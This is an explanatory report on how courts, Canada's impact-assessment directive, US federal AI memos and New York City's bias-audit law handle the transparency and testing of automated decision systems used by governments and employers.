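On 27 February 2025, the court ruled on how automated decisions must be explained, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the organisation responsible must describe the procedure it applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A formula alone would not be enough. If the organisation claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person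 may see. This resembles the ACM council's proposal to show sensitive material only to authorised reviewers, and it would have given Loomis an option between full disclosure and none.

In March 2026 the court considered when a request for one's own data becomes abusive. An Austrian had subscribed to a German optician's newsletter and asked for his data 13 days later, Mondaq reports. People use the same right of access to demand explanations of automated decisions, though the ruling was not about such decisions. A pending EU proposal would let organisations refuse or charge for a request if they have reasonable grounds to believe the person is abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. The law firm Arthur Cox writes in *Brillen Rottler* that this would lower the burden of proof, in contrast to the ruling. An agency might then try to refuse someone who wants an explanation in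 order to sue over a lost benefit.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Many Dutch parents spent years in court without getting relief. From the mid-2000s, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits, often in full and over small paperwork errors. In 2013 it began using a risk model to choose which applications staff should check. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score, and staff could not see why the model had selected a case.

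Parents appealed, but until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted the tax authority's view that a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs could lose the entire benefit. A parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month. The SyRI ruling, ten months before the committee's report, did not help these parents because it concerned a different system.

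The model was only one cause of the harm to these families. Officials enforcing a harsh law could have ruined many of them without any software, and explaining the risk score would not have cancelled their debts.

### Lawsuits compared with disclosure rules

| System | In use from | Challenge filed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston's EVAAS ratings | 2011 | 2014 | Contract dropped in 2016; settlement in 2017 |
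| COMPAS in Wisconsin | 2012 | 2015 (appeal) | Still allowed in 2016, with limits and warnings |
| Arkansas's RUGs | 2016 | 2017 | Barred statewide in 2018 |
| Arkansas's second algorithm | 2019 | 2019 | Appeals process changed in 2023 |
| SyRI | 2014 | 2018 | Law struck down in 2020 |

Courts stopped RUGs and SyRI, and a lawsuit probably helped keep EVAAS from returning. Nobody has traced a comparable withdrawal to New York's register. Litigation therefore has a better record than the register of changing what governments do, although these are well-known cases and lawsuits that failed early attract less attention. There is less evidence that litigation reduced harm. The first Arkansas order protected seven people's hours of care while their case continued, but none of the courts measured whether the decisions that followed were more accurate.

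Every successful challenge was backed by an organisation, whether a union with more than 6,100 members, a legal aid office or a coalition of campaign groups. A win in one place left similar systems running elsewhere. Algorithms also cut home care in states such as Pennsylvania, Iowa and New York, and thousands of people had to contest the results, according to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database. Arkansas itself began using an algorithm in late 2020 that flagged tens of thousands of unemployment claims as suspicious, as *Unemployment Benefits ID Checks* recounts, and Legal Aid had to investigate again.

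Federal law also makes it harder to sue a state over a harm that has ended. The Eighth Circuit let Elder's case proceed partly because the agency reassessed her every year and allegedly had no plans to change its methods (Justia's *U.S. 8th Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*). In August 2025 the same court rejected a Nebraska woman's suit over the notice that ended her Medicaid coverage, because she had not alleged a continuing violation (ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim*).

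Lawsuits also depend on disclosure, because people can't challenge a system unless they know it affected them. Teachers in Houston received their ratings, and patients in Arkansas noticed when their carers stopped coming, but a family that New York's child-welfare tool selects for extra review may never find out.

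## Canada's impact assessments for government algorithms

Canada's federal government has had to disclose some of its automated decision systems since 2020, whether or not anyone sues. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees how federal departments operate, imposed this duty through its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive took effect on 1 April 2019 and gave departments a year to comply (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2021).

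Before a department starts using an automated decision system, it must complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the result. Reisman and colleagues had wanted the public to be able to comment on an assessment and challenge it, but Canada's version is a questionnaire that the department fills in itself. The answers produce a score that determines what else the department has to do.

### Which decisions the directive covers

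The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out five conditions. The directive applies only to a system that meets all of them:

1. A federal department uses it. About 97 institutions count as departments.
2. The department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly changed it since then.
3. It makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.
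4. It replaces or assists human judgement.
5. It affects real clients, even if only in a pilot.

The directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision, if the officer sees a score, recommendation or summary that the software produced. It can also cover simple software, if people used their own judgement to write its rules. It would probably cover a points formula like the one that cut home care in Arkansas, though New York's definition might not. It would not cover a program that only applies an age limit from a regulation.

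The directive has significant exclusions. It does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency because of the law that created the agency, although tax authorities also use risk models, as the Dutch one did in the childcare affair. National security systems are also exempt, though the Government of Canada encourages departments to follow as much of the directive as they safely can.

### How the answers become a score

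A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publishes the second version. The current edition, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 106 questions:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
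| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Total risk points (R)** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Safeguards | 37 | 67 |
| **Total mitigation points (M)** | **41** | **77** |

Safeguards reduce the score only if they earn at least 80 percent of the mitigation points, which means 62 of the 77:

score = R, if M is below 62

score = 0.85 × R, if M is 62 or more

The department then divides the score by 169. A result of up to 25 percent is Level I (little or no impact), 26 to 50 percent is Level II (moderate), 51 to 75 percent is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

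Suppose a system has 48 risk points, which is 28 percent of the maximum and puts it in Level II. If it gets 62 points for its safeguards, its risk score drops to 40.8, or 24 percent, and it moves to Level I. With 61 safeguard points, it would stay in Level II. The deduction can never lower a system by more than one level, and a system with the maximum risk score would remain in Level IV.

The weights are open to question because data can add more points than impact, so how a department handles information can count for slightly more than how the decision affects people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells departments that don't know an answer to "select the lowest score option". This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but on risk questions a department that hasn't looked into a risk can score lower than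 one that has.

### What each level requires

The main duties at each level are as follows, according to the April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice wherever people use the service | Notice, plus a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
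| Explanation | Published, for common results | Given to the person with any refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A person makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

At every level, a department must test its data and model for unintended bias before launch, monitor the results, tell people how they can contest a decision, and publish information on how well the system works. If a department uses proprietary software, the government must keep the right to test the software and to let outsiders audit it when an investigation or court case requires this. Whittaker and colleagues wanted a full waiver of trade secrecy, but the directive still protects the software against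 unauthorised disclosure.

The peer reviewer can be an academic, a researcher from a non-governmental organisation, a contractor or an expert from another part of government. The immigration department, IRCC, built a model to assess work permit applications from young people abroad. According to IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, the reviewers were a data science team at the foreign ministry, and so worked for the same government.

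No score bars a department from using a system. The Treasury Board can refuse to approve a Level IV system, but systems below Level III need no approval from outside the project.

### A worked example from unemployment insurance

Canada's employment department has to recalculate unemployment benefits when new information about a claim comes in. This has produced about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and the backlog grew during the pandemic. The department trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise a person's benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. Officials could then close the claims in the last group and concentrate on the others. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how the answers added up:

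| Area | Points | Answers that earned them |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 2 | Service would be slow or inefficient without the system |
| Decision | 1 | It concerns social assistance |
| Impact | 9 | Partial automation (2); reversible and brief effects (2); "little to no impact" in five areas (5) |
| Data | 18 | Personal information (6); several data sources (4); links to other systems (4); security and origin of the data (4) |
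| **Total** | **30** | |

The department seems to have used the scale in the 2024 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which allowed up to 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points. The model's safeguards earned 29 mitigation points, or 63 percent, too few for a deduction. Its 30 risk points were 24 percent of the maximum, which put it in Level I, so the department did not need to notify claimants or commission a peer review.

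On the current scale, 30 points would be 18 percent, and the model would need 44 points to reach Level II. The extra questions could make up some of the difference. According to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), departments must now say whether they have compared the system's performance for different groups, and how badly it could affect someone it wrongly overlooks.

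The same analyst had used an older questionnaire to assess an earlier model for the same task. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for that project shows that the model received only 27 points but was placed in Level II, which requires a notice and a peer review. Level II starts above 25 percent of the maximum score, so the maximum must then have been below 108. When the Treasury Board adds questions, the maximum rises, so a system can drop a level without becoming any safer.

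The answers had also changed. In the earlier assessment, the analyst answered yes when asked whether the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which added three points. In the later one, the answer was no. If a yes was still worth three points, it would have raised the later model's score to 33 points, or 26 percent, and moved it into Level II. The peer review requirement therefore probably depended on this one answer, which the department did not have to justify.

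Both assessments say the model was 90 percent accurate in identifying unchanged claims. The earlier one says that only about 10 percent of recalculations lead to a change. If the accuracy figure means that 90 percent of the claims marked "no change" were unchanged, the model did no better than closing claims at random. If it means that the model recognised 90 percent of the unchanged claims, it doesn't show how many people missed out on money. The department estimated that someone wrongly denied an increase would lose $300 (median) or $900 (average), but left this estimate out of the later assessment.

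As safeguards, staff checked a random sample of closed claims, and an officer would recalculate a benefit if the claimant asked. But notice to claimants is not required for a Level I system, so many would have had no reason to ask.

A higher impact level doesn't guarantee that the government will disclose a system's rules either. In an assessment of a Level II system, IRCC (2023) wrote that it might withhold the rules to protect the integrity of the immigration system. Part of how the automated system works could therefore stay hidden from the public even after an assessment, a notice and a peer review.

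### How many systems have an assessment

In April 2024 the government's public collection contained 18 assessments. By then, Joanna Redden of Western University had found 303 automated tools, 95 percent of them at federal agencies, for a database called the Tracking Automated Government (TAG) register. Redden compiled the list over two years, with some help, from news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*.

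A government spokesperson said the gap exists because many of the tools have no direct impact on individuals or businesses, so the directive does not cover them. This is true of some tools, such as the AI that the fisheries department uses to spot marine mammals in aerial images. But the TAG register also includes tools that sort visa applications, and the government's own guide lists triaging applications among the uses the directive can cover.

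The compliance rate can't be calculated from the two totals because nobody has published how many tools needed an assessment. Redden often could not find out when an agency had introduced a tool or whether it was still in use, and both facts affect whether the directive applies.

By August 2024 the government had published 22 assessments, nearly half of them from IRCC (Kaye 2024, *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*). The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists at least two more, one from August 2025 on facial recognition for passports and another from November 2025 on study permit extensions. That makes at least 24, provided the government has not removed any.

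The Treasury Board's staff oversee compliance with the directive, which has no outside regulator. Benoit Deshaies, who helped run the process, told Kaye that the assessments had improved over five years but still varied in quality. He said departments do better work when they consult his team, but they don't have to. IT staff, who may know little about law or human rights, often carried out the early assessments.

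### The register of November 2025

According to a summary by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, people the government consulted during the directive's third review asked for a public register of automated decision systems. In November 2025 the government published its first AI Register, which lists 409 systems from 42 institutions. The register's scope is much wider than the directive's because it includes systems that make no decisions about people.

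In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed every entry. They first counted systems by intended user, stage of development, supplier and use of personal information. They then coded the descriptions using ADMAPS, a framework that covers how algorithms, office procedures and staff judgement interact in public agencies. One researcher did the initial coding and refined it with the other three. They did not measure how often independent coders would have agreed, so the counts are more reliable than the interpretations.

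About 86 percent of the systems were for government employees. Thirty-nine percent were in production and 44 percent were still in development. About 21 percent used personal information, and the entries for another 24 percent did not specify what data the systems used.

The 86 percent figure describes who operates a system, so it doesn't support the government's claim that most of its AI has little direct effect on the public. An employee may use a system to make decisions about someone else. Border officers, for example, use a name-matching tool called Fuzzy Search to flag travellers and goods as high risk. It draws on 28 collections of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in its entry about how officers review the flags, so a traveller can't tell whether a flag is a suggestion or leads automatically to a search.

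Other entries have similar gaps. Few describe staff training, and many don't mention possible errors. Das and colleagues also found few completed impact assessments among the entries. IRCC processes visa, study permit and work permit applications with a tool called Chinook, which critics have questioned for years. The register has no entry under that name, though the tool may be listed under another.

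The unemployment insurance model is also in the register. For this system, the assessment is more useful than the register because it records the answers and safeguards as well as the tool's purpose. The register is better for finding out what other systems exist. Outsiders could check the government's claim about scope if departments published an assessment with every entry that needs one and gave a reason wherever they think none is needed.

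### Whether assessments have changed any systems

Immigration lawyers provide the clearest evidence that anyone uses the assessments. William Tao is an immigration and refugee lawyer in British Columbia, and Kaye reports that the assessments are the main public source of information about the software that helps decide his clients' cases. Tao had tried with little success to obtain the analyses of how IRCC's tools affect different groups. In 2023 the government added such an analysis to the assessment process, and IRCC published one with its assessment of the work permit model for young people. Lawyers learned from this analysis that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool sorted applicants.

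Tao, who had previously criticised the assessment process, called this openness a breath of fresh air. The practice also seems to have spread, as five of six IRCC assessments on a page of the Open Government Portal list this kind of analysis among their keywords. The directive has therefore changed what at least one department discloses and given lawyers something specific to question. Kaye does not report that a lawyer has used an assessment to win a case.

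Neither Kaye nor Das and colleagues describe a system that a department dropped or redesigned because of its assessment, though this may have happened without becoming public. A department completes the first questionnaire while it can still change the design, but has to publish only the final one. If the first assessment exposed a serious problem and the department fixed it, the public would see only the improved system. If the department abandoned the project, it might never publish an assessment. Publishing both versions would make such changes visible.

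There is even less evidence on harm. The directive requires departments to publish information on how effective their systems are, but a single accuracy figure, like the one in the unemployment insurance assessment, is of little use for judging harm. To find out whether claimants were better off, the department would need to compare the errors in closed claims with the errors officers make, and check whether a notice or peer review reduced either.

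### Disclosure in other countries

Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to publish algorithm registers, according to Das and colleagues. The Dutch national government opened its own register in December 2022, and in 2024 the British government made a common reporting standard mandatory for central departments. Both resemble New York's list more than Canada's directive, because they describe tools but don't calculate a score that triggers further duties.

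The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found that only 18 percent of 135 countries require disclosure of the algorithmic systems their governments use, while 58 percent have some kind of framework on the transparency of AI in general.

Adams and colleagues also looked for evidence that governments were acting on their frameworks. They found it in 55 percent of cases where a framework was active, and in 45 percent of such cases in developing countries. These figures cover all the policy areas in the index, including children's rights and labour protection, so the rate for disclosure rules alone may differ. The data end on 30 September 2025, so they leave out Canada's AI Register.

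## Testing requirements for United States federal agencies

United States federal agencies must stop using high-risk AI that they have not tested and assessed. As written, this rule is firmer than Canada's. It was set by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and operate, and grew out of an order that mainly directed agencies to list their AI.

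### From a list to a duty to test

In December 2020, President Donald Trump's *Executive Order 13960* required most civilian agencies to publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. Agencies also had to test their AI regularly against nine principles, such as accuracy and transparency, and fix or retire any system that fell short, but the order did not specify any tests. Congress later wrote the inventory requirement into law, so a president can't abolish it alone.

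The Biden administration turned the general principle into specific duties in March 2024. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to follow them or stop using the AI, though they could request an extension of up to a year. FedScoop, a federal technology news site, reported that OMB approved extensions for five AI uses at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

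After Trump returned to office, OMB replaced the memo on 3 April 2025. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, merged the two categories into one, "high-impact AI", and gave agencies another 365 days. Much of the 2024 memo survived:

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Impact assessment, with a reviewer who did not develop the system | Required | Required |
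| Monitoring | Ongoing, with new tests at least once a year | Ongoing, with periodic human review |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |
| AI that doesn't comply | Agency must stop using it | Agency must stop using it |
| Comparing performance across demographic groups | Required if the AI affects rights | No specific requirement |
| Telling people that AI led to a decision against them | Required if the AI affects rights | No specific requirement |
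| Choosing a human alternative | Required where practicable if the AI affects rights | Only in pilots, when possible |

Agencies must still consider civil rights in their assessments and watch for violations of civil rights law. But an agency could now meet the testing requirement with one overall accuracy figure, which would hide gaps between groups like those ProPublica found in COMPAS. The loss of individual notice also weakens the right to appeal.

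In 2017, AI Now recommended that the companies selling a system lead its testing. Under both memos, the agency using the system leads instead. If a vendor withholds its code and data, even as trade secrets, the agency must still test the system. It can query the system itself, or send the vendor test cases and get the results back. Neither memo sets a maximum error rate, so each agency decides whether its own system is good enough. M-25-21 also creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed by an untested system can't sue under it.

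The 2025 memo added an exemption for pilot programs of limited scale and duration, if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. Intelligence agencies and national security systems are also exempt.

### Which uses count as high-impact

Both memos apply the minimum practices when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on matters such as rights or safety. OMB added that phrase between its 2023 draft and the final 2024 memo, according to the Security Industry Association's *What Security Companies Need to Know About the New OMB Guidance* (2024). The association, a trade group, had asked for definitions that covered only truly high-risk applications.

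But the 2024 memo also had a broader test. OMB listed sensitive purposes, such as predicting reoffending, screening job applicants and detecting benefit fraud, and presumed that the practices applied to any AI used to "control or significantly influence" the outcome. An agency's chief AI officer could overturn the presumption by finding that the AI was not a principal basis for the decision. The officer had to make this finding personally, support it with a risk assessment and report it to OMB within 30 days.

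In 2025, OMB barely changed the definition but made it much easier for an agency to decide that a system falls outside it. OMB kept a similar list but limited it to AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision. An official other than the chief AI officer can now find that a system falls outside the definition. That official must notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB sees the finding on request.

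Suppose software ranks prisoners by risk, and a panel reads the ranking alongside each prisoner's file before deciding on early release. Under M-24-10, the agency had to follow the minimum practices unless its chief AI officer justified an exception. Under M-25-21, the agency can conclude from the start that the panel relies mainly on the file, so the software is not high-impact. It could also read the memo as covering the software, because a decision can have more than one principal basis, and OMB told agencies that AI can be high-impact even when a person oversees the decision.

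Agencies have applied the test for high-impact AI inconsistently. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one labelled it high-impact. Within the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement labelled uses not high-impact when the output wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection labelled such uses high-impact, while noting that the output wasn't the sole basis.

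Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that a simpler question would be whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Offices would probably agree on the answer more often, but the practices would cover many more systems, including some unimportant ones.

### What agencies reported for 2025

Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, 445 of them high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had 215 of the high-impact uses, nearly half.

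Published growth rates for federal AI use differ because they start from different 2024 totals. Government Executive reports a 105 percent increase from 1,757 uses. Brookings reports a 69 percent increase, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. Part of the increase came from fuller reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects, according to its spokeswoman in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. On Brookings' count, NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the growth.

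NASA also affects the share of uses that agencies class as risky, which fell from 16.5 percent in 2024 to 12.3 percent in 2025. Without NASA, the 2025 figure would be about 14 percent. The rest of the fall could come from agencies relabelling uses or adding more low-risk tools.

Tracking the same uses over time gives better evidence, and Brookings matched more than 1,000 between 2024 and 2025 by agency and name. Of the 207 that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 were labelled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. Nine of those 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and one of the 32 helps FBI field offices triage threats. For more than half of the 32, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses gained the label. Agencies therefore relabelled some uses, but only a minority of those matched. The matching misses any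 use that an agency renamed, and about 140 of the 351 uses flagged in 2024 had no match.

Brookings also found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about risk management. It counted an answer of "in process" as missing if the agency was already using the system. Some of these gaps may exist because the inventories were due on 28 January 2026, but agencies had until 3 April to put the practices in place.

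### The deadline of 3 April 2026

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes very different responses:

| Agency | Response |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine compliance fields for each of 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short; listed one high-impact use |
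| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but listed its monitoring plan as unfinished and its independent review as not completed |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information about appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
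| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Published no update and did not reply |

The VA's 90 entries are hard to reconcile with Brookings' figure. They would make up at least a fifth of all 445 high-impact uses, so if they were complete, at most 80 percent could be missing information. Brookings probably analysed the VA's earlier entries or judged some of the new ones incomplete.

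Some of the relabelling looks reasonable. The Energy Department's two uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory, and an office assistant is seldom a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But relabelling is also the easiest way to avoid the required practices. It removes all of them at once and requires only a written finding and a public summary. An agency can instead ask its chief AI officer to waive a required practice, but waivers, which FedScoop found to be rare, require a risk assessment, a report to OMB within 30 days and a new certification every year.

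### What happened after the deadline

FedScoop reported that the Department of Homeland Security published its update in mid-July, more than three months late. It is unclear whether the departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services have since published theirs.

The department's January inventory shows how narrowly an agency can interpret "principal basis". According to FedScoop, DHS decided that ELITE, a tool made by Palantir, was not high-impact because it produces only standardised address data. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) describes ICE agents using the tool to map "potential deportation targets" in an area. Even if an agent makes every arrest decision, the map can influence which neighbourhoods agents visit and whom they find there. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, found that DHS was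 already interpreting the phrase narrowly under M-24-10, before the 2025 memo.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, encouraged other agencies to make a similar argument. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that OPM told agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, although pre-employment screening is on OMB's list. OPM reasoned that when an official independently reviews the data and logic behind an AI recommendation, the decision has its own justification. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool could then strongly influence who gets hired without being subject to the practices.

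OPM's reasoning holds only if officials have time to review the AI's recommendations properly. In October an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If employees approve recommendations without checking them, the AI is the principal basis for the decision, whatever its label. The EU Court of Justice reasoned similarly in the SCHUFA case.

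An agency that reports no high-impact uses may still have some. The Small Business Administration had identified none by April, but in September its inspector general concluded that it needed better classifications for high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

A DHS directive that took effect in September also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the department's own AI rules, including its ban on improper mass surveillance, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). A waiver must be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions for waiving the minimum practices should still apply. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, pointed out that the directive requires no independent review, public notice or expiry date for a waiver.

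### Completed forms and better systems

In February 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had included the required information in its AI inventory. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), however, the entries give little detail about how well immigration enforcement tools perform. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and Immigration and Customs Enforcement did not meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. Complete entries may also be wrong, and GAO had earlier recommended that DHS start verifying the accuracy of its submissions.

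The inventories can show that an agency reports having tested a system, and comparing two editions can show that the agency retired the system or changed its label. The inventories are not designed to show what a test found or whether the agency fixed anything as a result.

The VA's 90 completed entries therefore show only that it did the paperwork. Some cover tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, where a missed finding could delay treatment, but a completed field doesn't show that a tool now misses fewer findings. The VA's withdrawal of four uses is better evidence that the requirements changed its conduct, because agencies had to stop using noncompliant AI by the deadline. But the VA may have had other reasons for withdrawing them, and patients benefited only if the tools were doing more harm than good.

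To show that testing improved one of these tools, the VA would have to publish the tool's error rate before the test, the fault the test exposed, the change that followed and the error rate afterwards on similar cases. Agencies already record part of this in their impact assessments, which must cover expected benefits, data quality and the independent reviewer's concerns. But M-25-21, unlike Canada's rules, does not require agencies to publish the assessments. Friedler told FedScoop that the VA's 2025 inventory gave less detail than the previous year's about how it protects veterans from inappropriate uses of AI. She added that the department may be taking just as much care without reporting it.

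## New York City's bias audits for hiring tools

The federal testing rules cover only the AI that federal agencies use. New York City was the first place in the world to make private companies test commercial software for bias, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). Its Local Law 144 became law in late 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023 after two delays. The law bars employers from using certain hiring and promotion tools without a recent bias audit, which measures whether a tool's results differ between groups.

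Like the federal rules, New York's law makes the organisation that uses a system responsible for testing it, rather than the company that sells it. Wright and colleagues explain that a city can regulate employers within its borders but not software developers based elsewhere. Most employers rent their hiring software, so the law holds them responsible for products they did not build and often can't inspect.

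### What employers have to do

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote its detailed rules. A tool is covered if it uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to help decide whom to hire or promote, and if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The rules recognise three ways of doing this:

1. The employer relies only on the tool's score, ranking or label.
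2. The employer gives that output more weight than any other factor.
3. The employer lets the output overrule conclusions reached in another way, including by a person.

This test is narrower than the federal "principal basis" test, because only one factor can outweigh all the others. Screening applicants counts as a hiring decision, but searching a database of CVs for people to invite does not, according to DCWP's official guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

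An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor examine it every year. The auditor must not have helped develop, sell or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city does not license or approve auditors. A vendor can arrange one audit for its customers to share, but each employer remains responsible for having a valid audit.

The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the share of each group that the tool selected, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The audit covers sex, race and combinations of the two, but not age or disability.

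Employers must give applicants who live in the city at least 10 business days' notice of any such tool and the qualifications or characteristics it assesses. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request an accommodation under other laws, such as disability law. The employer doesn't otherwise have to offer a human alternative, so most people who object to the tool can be sure of avoiding it only by not applying.

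Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day, but they note that the law leaves unclear whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job posting. Applicants can't sue under the law.

Local Law 144 lets an employer keep using a tool whatever its audit finds, even if the tool selects women half as often as men, as long as the audit summary is online. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and DCWP refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

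### How auditors calculate the results

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 men and 800 women, and selects 300 of the men and 200 of the women:

selection rate for men = 300/1,000 = 0.30

selection rate for women = 200/800 = 0.25

impact ratio for women = 0.25/0.30 = 0.83

Under their long-standing four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact means that a practice puts a group at a disadvantage, whether or not the employer intended it. In this example, the ratio for women is just above 0.8, and it would have been below 0.8 if the tool had selected nine fewer women.

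The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio of 0.83 or 0.79 does not by itself determine whether an employer broke the law. Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate the ratio but sets no minimum.

Many tools give each applicant a score instead of a pass or fail. For these, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median for all applicants, and compares those rates. This can miss a large gap among the people with the best chance of being hired. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the employer interviews the top 10 percent:

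| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 500 (50%) | 500 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Scored in the top 10 percent | 150 (15%) | 50 (5%) | 0.33 |

The published audit would show an impact ratio of 1.00, indicating no disparity, even though men would get three-quarters of the interviews. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the median is an unrealistic cut-off because employers choose their own. It recommends that auditors measure gaps across the whole range of scores.

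### Gaps that disappear in combined data

The city also lets auditors combine data from different employers and different kinds of jobs. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants for warehouse jobs. For finance jobs, it selects 20 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants. In the combined data, the tool selects 80 of 200 applicants from each group, for an impact ratio of 1.00. For the finance jobs alone, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.50.

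*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found this pattern in about 4 million real applications for 1,700 positions, all screened by the vendor pymetrics. It applied the four-fifths rule to each position separately and also required the gap to be statistically significant. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports that 26 percent of Black applicants and 15 percent of Asian applicants had applied for at least one position where the tool had an adverse impact on their group. The combined figures did not show this problem. About 40,000 more applications would have advanced if the tool had selected Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group.

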